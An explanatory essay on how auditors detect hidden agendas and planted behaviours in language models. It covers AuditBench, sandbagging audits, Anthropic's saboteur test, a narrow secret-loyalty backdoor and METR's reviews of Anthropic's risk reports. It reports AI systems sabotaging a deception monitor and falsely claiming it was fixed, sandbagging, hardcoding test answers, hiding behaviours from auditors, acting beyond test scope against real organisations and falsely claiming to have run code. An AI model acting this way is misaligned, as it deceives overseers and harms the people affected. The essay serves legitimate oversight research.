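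In a study published in May 2025, the American political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants judged most models to lean left, and Republicans and Democrats largely agreed. They rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, followed by xAI's, and DeepSeek's as close to neutral.

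A political slant does not prove a hidden agenda. The model from Elon Musk's company leans left, which is presumably not what he wants. A model can lean one way because of the text it learned from, or because the people who rated its answers in training preferred a certain tone. It can even pick up a foreign government's restrictions. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies and found that American models sometimes acted as if the speech laws of countries such as China or Thailand applied to users elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). It is hard to see what an American company would gain by arranging that.

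These tests for slant can also miss an agenda. The February instruction protected two men from one accusation, which a test covering 100 topics might not have included. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test a few months after users had caught it searching for its owner's opinions. DeepSeek looked neutral to Americans because the questions concerned American politics. A model whose hidden loyalty appeared only under a trigger would also pass, so auditors need other methods to look for that kind of loyalty.

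A broad instruction to favour one party would be difficult to hide from a slant test with 1,350 paired requests. But the result applies only to the version tested, and somebody can change a chatbot's politics overnight, as xAI's users learned in May 2025.

### What sellers must tell the US government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It directs developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them (White House (2025)). This is close to a ban on hidden agendas, since it covers only judgments that are both deliberate and undisclosed.

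Sellers can meet the order's disclosure requirement by handing over the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The order also directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable (Federal Register, 2025).

The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad output. They may ask for more, including details of training and evaluations (ExecutiveGov). Contracts must let an agency terminate if a seller refuses to correct a violation, and the guidance expires in December 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to its own purchasing in May 2026.

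Agencies do not have to request the system prompt, the document that exposed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump. An agency that does request it will receive the seller's copy and face the same uncertainty as readers of xAI's GitHub page. Lawfare criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for being lenient about existing contracts.

The word "intentionally" also makes the rule harder to enforce. xAI could answer a complaint about Grok's searches by saying that nobody had planned them. It might even have defended the February instruction by arguing that any user could make Grok print it. To show otherwise, an agency would need training records and internal messages, and the guidance does not require it to request either.

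## Language models with planted hidden behaviours: how often auditors find them

If an audit of TikTok or X finds nothing, there may have been no hidden agenda, or the auditors may have missed it. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't work out how often such audits succeed. With language models, researchers can test this by training a model to behave in a certain way, giving it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and checking the auditors' conclusions. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

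If researchers do this with enough models, they can calculate a detection rate, the share of models with a hidden behaviour that the audit correctly identifies. If they also include models without a hidden behaviour, they can calculate a false-alarm rate, the share of those that the audit wrongly flags. The two rates determine the likelihood ratio of an audit's result, which nobody could calculate for the audits of real feeds.

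### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. All were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in almost every conversation. Others appeared only in particular settings. Some models subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others gave only praise to users who worked at Anthropic, the company behind much of this research, but ordinary feedback to everyone else.

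The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write the target model's system prompt and hold long conversations with the model. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each audit 16 times, with 13 different sets of tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone. The current version of their paper gives 35.5%, along with these results for some of the other tools.

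| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts that began the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts that had the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

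The three best tools all take a model out of its usual role as an assistant, which can bring out things it learned in training but would not tell a user. For example, the agent had the model that praised Anthropic's staff write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as employees of different AI companies and observed the favouritism. It identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through conversation alone.

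A helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own for the same three techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone. All three techniques need only black-box access, but people using a chatbot's app can't apply them because the app controls how the conversation is set up.

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, had mixed results. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. They helped with some behaviours. Auditors using conversation alone identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe the first one's activations in words, the figure was 14. But it was 15 with each of two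 prompting tools, which don't use the model's activations.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 37% figure is an average, so it depends on the mix of models tested.

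### Evidence that the auditor missed

Some tools found the right evidence but did not help the agent reach the right answer, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent took it for flattery and guessed wrong. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool showed that concepts related to the input and output formats of programming contests were active inside the model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

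In other cases the agent hardly used its tools. It never tried the raw-text technique in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Tools could also mislead the agent. When the researchers pushed models towards honesty, the models often produced confessions of misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably narrow this gap, since that model dates from October 2025 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But a stronger investigator would still need useful evidence, and most of the tools provided very little on the hardest models.

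Newer methods try to get a model to describe its own behaviours by attaching a trained add-on. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known behaviours. An agent with this tool succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found a way of training such add-ons that raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points.

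One of Shenoy and colleagues' tests was especially close to the problem of hidden agendas. They attached the add-on to a model with 52 planted habits, all of which served the concealed aim of scoring well with the automated graders used in training. The model described 16 of the habits but never mentioned the aim. An auditor could therefore have learned of many odd behaviours without finding out what connected them.

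### False alarms

AuditBench's main results don't include a false-alarm rate because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The agent also had ten guesses, but few people would call an outside audit a success if the auditor publicly accused a company of ten things and was right about one.

Methods that rely on a model's own account of itself are particularly prone to false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their add-on often makes a model describe behaviours it doesn't have, drawn from the add-on's training examples. Even without an add-on, a model with no planted behaviour may give incriminating answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B did so on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, and affirmed that it had a hidden objective. People who asked Grok to explain its replies about South Africa faced the same problem.

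*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from innocent ones. Sandbagging means performing worse in a test than one is able to. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave some of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell which models were sandbagging. It got four of the five wrong, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three innocent models.

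The second team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Taylor and colleagues warn that rates from one team and so few models aren't reliable. The first team had also designed its benign models to look suspicious, so an auditor would presumably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary ones. But ordinary models have quirks too, and an auditor looking for a hidden agenda may read too much into them.

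The most effective technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A developer could therefore use it to remove any sandbagging without learning whether the model had been doing it.

### Anthropic's test with saboteurs

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop later ones, so a model that aimed to harm the company would have many opportunities. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether the company's audits would notice such a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two innocent versions. In one test, a saboteur had to fix repeated crashes in a program that monitored other models for signs of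 deception. It emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Petri first generated about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, a researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

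Petri's scores and summary reports identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, and Petri usually flagged those conversations. But all five models, including the innocent ones, misbehaved in scattered and erratic ways, so average scores did not set these two apart. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. As on AuditBench, the automated auditor had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. Outsiders could easily copy Bowman's remedy, which requires a person to read the worst conversations instead of relying on aggregate scores.

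Five correct answers out of five is an impressive result from a small sample. A method that catches 37% of sabotaging models would catch three in a row about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A method that wrongly flags half of innocent models would clear two in a row one time in four.

The conditions also favoured the auditor. Bowman worked for Anthropic and knew how its models normally behaved, which an outside auditor might not. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, and it spread to some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to see it. However, the innocent models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

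Treutlein and colleagues expect two kinds of saboteur to be much harder to catch. One does slightly bad work that looks like honest mistakes, so no single conversation reveals the sabotage. The other recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over.

### A hidden loyalty to one politician

The hidden behaviours in AuditBench include a mild loyalty to Russia. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a narrower and more dangerous loyalty. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one unnamed politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

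The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that contained the trigger, compared with at most 2.5% of those that looked similar but lacked the trigger and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models with sets of fixed prompts, using five black-box techniques. They varied how much the auditor knew beforehand.

| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
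|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The trigger, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the trigger | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

These percentages are shares of replies, so they aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's 37%, which is a share of whole audits. The 17% is five incriminating replies out of 30, and an auditor who received five would have caught the model. The row of zeros for auditors who knew the trigger is more worrying. They knew when to expect the behaviour but not whom it served, and the prompts drew out no incriminating replies.

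Petri's automated conversations did no better. They couldn't reliably separate the loyal models from untouched ones until the auditor knew both the beneficiary and the trigger, which left little to discover. Even then the evidence was ambiguous, because the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the main trained models, but a human reviewer also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest untouched model. A model that weak may encourage an extremist regardless of which politician the extremist supports.

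Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with other politicians swapped in and everything else unchanged. With fixed prompts, one of the loyal models gave incriminating replies 18% of the time for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. The comparison works like the paired emails that Republicans used to test Gmail's filter. It can confirm that a model favours a particular beneficiary, but only if auditors already suspect that beneficiary.

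Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers took random samples of 100 training conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. When 12.5% of the data was planted to instil the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When the planted share was about 3%, only one of the three highest-rated conversations was. A sample of 100 would contain about three planted conversations at that level, so the method missed most of them. But finding one is enough to start an investigation, and it may name the beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger caution that somebody more skilled could write training data that looks harmless.

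Access to training data also made a difference in an earlier contest. Sheshadri and colleagues recall that three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model at Anthropic. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. Outside auditors, too, can usually only query a model. The training summaries that US agencies request from chatbot sellers would probably not mention a few thousand planted conversations.

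### What a clean audit is worth

Detection rates make it possible to say how much comfort people should take from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden agenda, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If *d* is the detection rate, then:

P(agenda after a clean audit) = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden agenda and an audit detects 37% of such agendas, the probability that the model has one and the audit misses it is 0.063. Adding the 90% probability that there is nothing to find gives 0.963, the probability that the audit finds nothing, assuming no false alarms. The probability that the model has an agenda after such an audit is therefore 0.063 / 0.963, or 6.5%.

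| Detection rate | Probability of an agenda after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 37% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

An audit with a 3% detection rate gives almost no reassurance, however thorough its report looks. AuditBench's conversational audit would reduce the original suspicion by about a third. Only the 90% detection rate in the last row comes close to clearing a model, and no tool has averaged near that rate on AuditBench.

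False alarms make both clean and positive audit results weaker evidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being guilty before an audit that catches 37% of guilty models but also flags 20% of innocent ones. A clean result lowers that probability only to 8.0%, because false alarms mean that fewer innocent models pass. A positive result would be proof if there were no false alarms, but here it raises the probability only to 17%, because most flagged models are innocent.

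An auditor who finds nothing in a long series of tests can estimate an upper limit on how often a hidden behaviour occurs. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from some set of situations, and the behaviour never appears. If its true rate were *r*, the probability of seeing nothing would be (1 − *r*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations from that set of situations.

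A rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high for a popular chatbot, because with ten million daily conversations it would mean 10,000 occurrences a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If the auditor notices only half the cases, the upper limit on the rate doubles to about 1 in 500.

The bigger weakness is that the limit applies only to the kinds of situations the auditor tested. If the 3,000 conversations were all about cooking, homework and travel, a model with Lamerton and Roger's hidden loyalty would pass every test but still encourage about seven in ten of the extremists who triggered it. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit for those topics but would not help the auditor find the trigger.

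### Searching for the right combination

An auditor could instead go through possible beneficiaries and triggers one by one. Lamerton and Roger suggest this, and used about 20 automated conversations to test each combination in their own study. With 200 possible beneficiaries and 500 possible triggers, the search would take:

200 × 500 × 20 = 2,000,000 runs

They consider a search of even moderate breadth too expensive, but that depends on the auditor's budget. At 10 cents a run, the search would cost $200,000, which would be hard for a university group to find but not for a government. False leads might be a greater burden. There would be 100,000 combinations, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would leave the auditor with about 1,000 to investigate. The search would also fail if the real beneficiary or trigger were not on the lists.

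Lamerton and Roger's results suggest a less laborious way to start. On their three main models, direct questions that named the politician revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of replies, even though the auditor didn't know the trigger. Asking 30 such questions about each of 200 possible beneficiaries would take 6,000 replies. This approach would be less dependable if the loyalty came from a smaller share of the training data, since the same questions then revealed it in at most 3% of replies. The people who checked those replies also knew what they were looking for.

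Auditors can also avoid guessing the trigger by testing how readily a model learns the suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on open examples of the behaviour, adjusting only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't. The method separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, even when the examples were only related to the planted behaviour.

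For a suspected loyalty, this method could replace the 500 triggers with a short training run for each beneficiary. But the seven models didn't include the one that favoured Russia, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The owner would also have to let auditors train the model. Some companies already sell a service that trains their models on customers' data, and they might adapt it for audits.

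Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no feasible test can find certain planted behaviours, so auditors' searches cannot be complete.

### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

The studies are useful to outside auditors only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as real ones. Planted behaviours may fairly closely resemble an agenda that people put into a model on purpose. An owner who wanted a chatbot to favour a politician could train it much as Lamerton and Roger trained theirs. The main difference is that the owner would probably have more money and more reason to choose the method hardest to detect.

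The comparison is much less certain when a model acquires an aim in ordinary training without anyone intending it. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through brief extra training on a single subject, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk in several ways and made sure that every version displayed it about equally often.

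Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into a normal stage of the model's training. If real agendas arise during normal training, tests on ordinary model organisms probably make some white-box tools look better than they are. The best results generally came from comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an outside auditor may not have. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the methods of planting didn't rank in the same order for every quirk and tool.

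Planting can also distort a model in a way that makes a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two published collections of models. In one, the planted models scored about 86% as well as the original model in general conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. When the researchers retrained these models more gently, the hidden rules of those that recovered most of their general ability also tended to become easier to read with one white-box tool. Tests on planted models can therefore understate detection rates as well as overstate them, so auditors can't simply adjust AuditBench's 37% downward.

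Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that acquired a hidden aim on its own and worked out when to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. But it might equally adapt to the auditors' methods, which Taylor and colleagues' models could not do.

Models also misbehave without anyone planting the behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. Such incidents are not enough to show a hidden agenda, but auditors can use them as real cases for testing their tools.

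Kane and colleagues did test their method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes expresses distress after several rounds of conversation, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't. When the researchers let training adjust only 5% of the available settings, Qwen learned to fake running code to 64% of the level it reached when training could adjust all of them. Under the same limit, it made no progress on two control behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The method can evidently pick up unplanted behaviours, but other researchers had already found both of these by different means. Nobody has a complete list of what these models do, so nobody can calculate what share of their unplanted behaviours the method would find.

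## Outside review of an AI company's safety claims: METR and Anthropic

When researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, they can check an auditor's answer against it. This check is not available for the models that companies sell. Developers instead use indirect evidence to argue that their models have no dangerous hidden aims, and some invite outsiders to review the argument. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published a review of one such argument by Anthropic.

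### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic had made the argument in a 186-page report on the risks from its models, published on 14 August. One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. The company raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

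The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on eight claims, several of which effectively deny a hidden agenda. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was "pervasive" and unknown to the company. It expected little harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which would include a loyalty activated by a trigger. It also considered the risk of "deliberately engineered misalignment", where a person plants the aim, to be low. Anthropic further claimed that the models were probably not concealing strong abilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases where a model was misaligned.

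Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment was very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training it had used, and its tests of the finished models. It said that each reason alone made such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose two checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time, but if the same cause always makes both fail, both will miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could cause several checks to fail together.

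### What METR saw and concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, although METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

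METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

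The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR already had some reason to doubt the monitoring. According to METR, one of its staff had spent three weeks earlier in the year attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

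Anthropic published some unflattering facts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses several, including a case where unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Such admissions make it less likely that the company was hiding everything embarrassing, but readers still have to trust that it did not leave out something worse.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

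METR could agree with Anthropic's rating and reject much of the case for it because the risk has several components. A simplified version is:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable) × P(safeguards fail)

Each probability here is conditional on the earlier conditions holding. The figures below are invented to show how a company and its reviewer might reach the same total for different reasons.

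| | Model is misaligned | Model is capable of causing a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's estimate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer's estimate | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |

The disagreement starts to matter when the company builds a more capable model. If the chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe rises to 10%, the company's total risk estimate rises to 0.02% and the reviewer's to 1%. A review that relies mainly on a model's weakness therefore provides very little assurance about its successors.

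Those successors may arrive quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered the figure highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

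METR had given Anthropic mixed reviews before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the August version of that claim. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

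The evidence about misalignment has been weak since at least March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR's main disagreement was that Anthropic's assessment could be less reliable if models notice they are being tested. Passing a test is not evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would be just as likely to pass.

### What access a model auditor needs

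Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need far more than query access to a model. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards bad behaviour, examine its internal signals and train it further to bring out concealed abilities. With records of how the company built and tested the model, they can work out where to look.

Later experiments support some parts of this argument better than others. On AuditBench, varied prompts usually helped the auditor more than white-box tools did, so looking inside a model is not necessarily better than questioning it well. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could reliably recover its sandbagging models' full performance only by training them, and inspecting training data exposed a planted loyalty that almost all the black-box questions had missed. The evidence as of 2026 therefore best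 supports letting auditors train copies of the model and read its development records.

An auditor also needs very many queries, because a hidden behaviour may have a rare trigger. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Relying on a company's information can be a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but it is a poor way to look for a concealed aim, because the company can pass on only what it has noticed.

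**Versions without safeguards.** The filters that companies use to block some dangerous requests and answers can also prevent an auditor from seeing what a model would have done without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. This was evidence of how the model behaves without those safeguards, but not that it had a hidden agenda.

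**Proof of which model is running.** An audit of a version without safeguards does not describe what customers receive, so an auditor should also test the deployed system and confirm that it runs the same model. The auditor could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with one taken from the machines that serve customers. The auditor would also have to compare the system prompt and filters, because xAI changed Grok's behaviour overnight with a new prompt. These checks would still miss models that a company uses only internally. One of the main subjects of Anthropic's August report was a model it identified only as "Model 2".

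**Reasoning traces.** A model may plan something in its written reasoning that it leaves out of its answer, but developers often hide or summarise this reasoning for ordinary users. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see the raw text for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Raw reasoning is less useful as evidence if a grader rewarded the model during training for reasoning that looks good, because the model may have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. This is a concern at Anthropic, which, according to thezvi's list of its disclosures, put a good deal of this grading pressure on its models' reasoning.

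**Logs.** In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it discovered that the search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic appears to have lost track of the missing transcripts rather than hidden them, and it noticed the gap because it had to share its records with an outsider.

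The wider search was also limited because Anthropic had Claude review the flagged transcripts. A first scan had flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read. An auditor who worried that Claude models share a hidden aim would want another company's model to repeat at least part of the review.

Staff interviews help auditors find out which records exist, which the academics who studied Facebook with Meta had trouble doing. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on staff interviews, written answers and an unredacted draft. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR (2026). The October 2026 review of misalignment was a step back because METR had only the report.

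### How reliable the tools for reading a model are

Auditors would need much less of this other evidence if they could read a model's aims directly from its internal signals. Anthropic's interpretability team studies those signals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate instead on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

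The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its working systems, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

That judgment comes from people with full access to the models and strong reasons to favor the method, so outside auditors with less access can hardly expect to do better. They can still use a translation as a lead. If it suggests that a model is thinking about a particular politician while answering a question about farming, an auditor can test the model with other politicians' names or search the training data for that politician's name. A translation that shows nothing suspicious would not establish that the model has no hidden agenda.

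### Why companies limit access

When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It gave its clearest reason for withholding evidence in this case, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for it, since faster rivals could make the whole industry more dangerous.

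METR's work in the autumn of 2026 suggests that deeper access can leave the public with less of the evidence.

| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Company data, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment claim, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, and did neither |
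| Assessment of research speed-up, November | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

A redaction can also change the impression a reader gets. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic said about its research in August. In public, the company said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two overall was plausible. The public statement conveyed much more confidence than the private one, though it was not false.

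Security is another reason to limit auditors' access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and every additional organisation with access is another target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Deployment logs also contain users' private conversations, so a company can't simply hand the logs to an auditor.

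Casper and colleagues had proposed ways around most of these problems. An auditor could run white-box tests remotely without downloading the weights, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements protect the model and its users fairly well, but the public still can't see the evidence behind the auditor's verdict.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

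METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk losing Anthropic's goodwill, which a small firm living on audit fees could not. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, because Anthropic decides who reviews its claims and how much they see.

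In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example and compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with banking fails on the second point, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

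Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he would soon join METR. A former employee knows which records to ask for, but may also have to judge the work of friends. Benton does not seem to be protecting Anthropic, since he says competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety.

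The October review is some evidence against the suspicion that METR is too friendly to Anthropic. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence would probably not have called the report "far from adequate", and Anthropic let METR publish that criticism. Anthropic's veto still matters even though it went unused, because the public sees only reviews that Anthropic doesn't block, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften its criticism. METR had better terms in November, when it could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

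Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants scientists to be able to form their own view of the difficult judgments. METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

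### The White House accord

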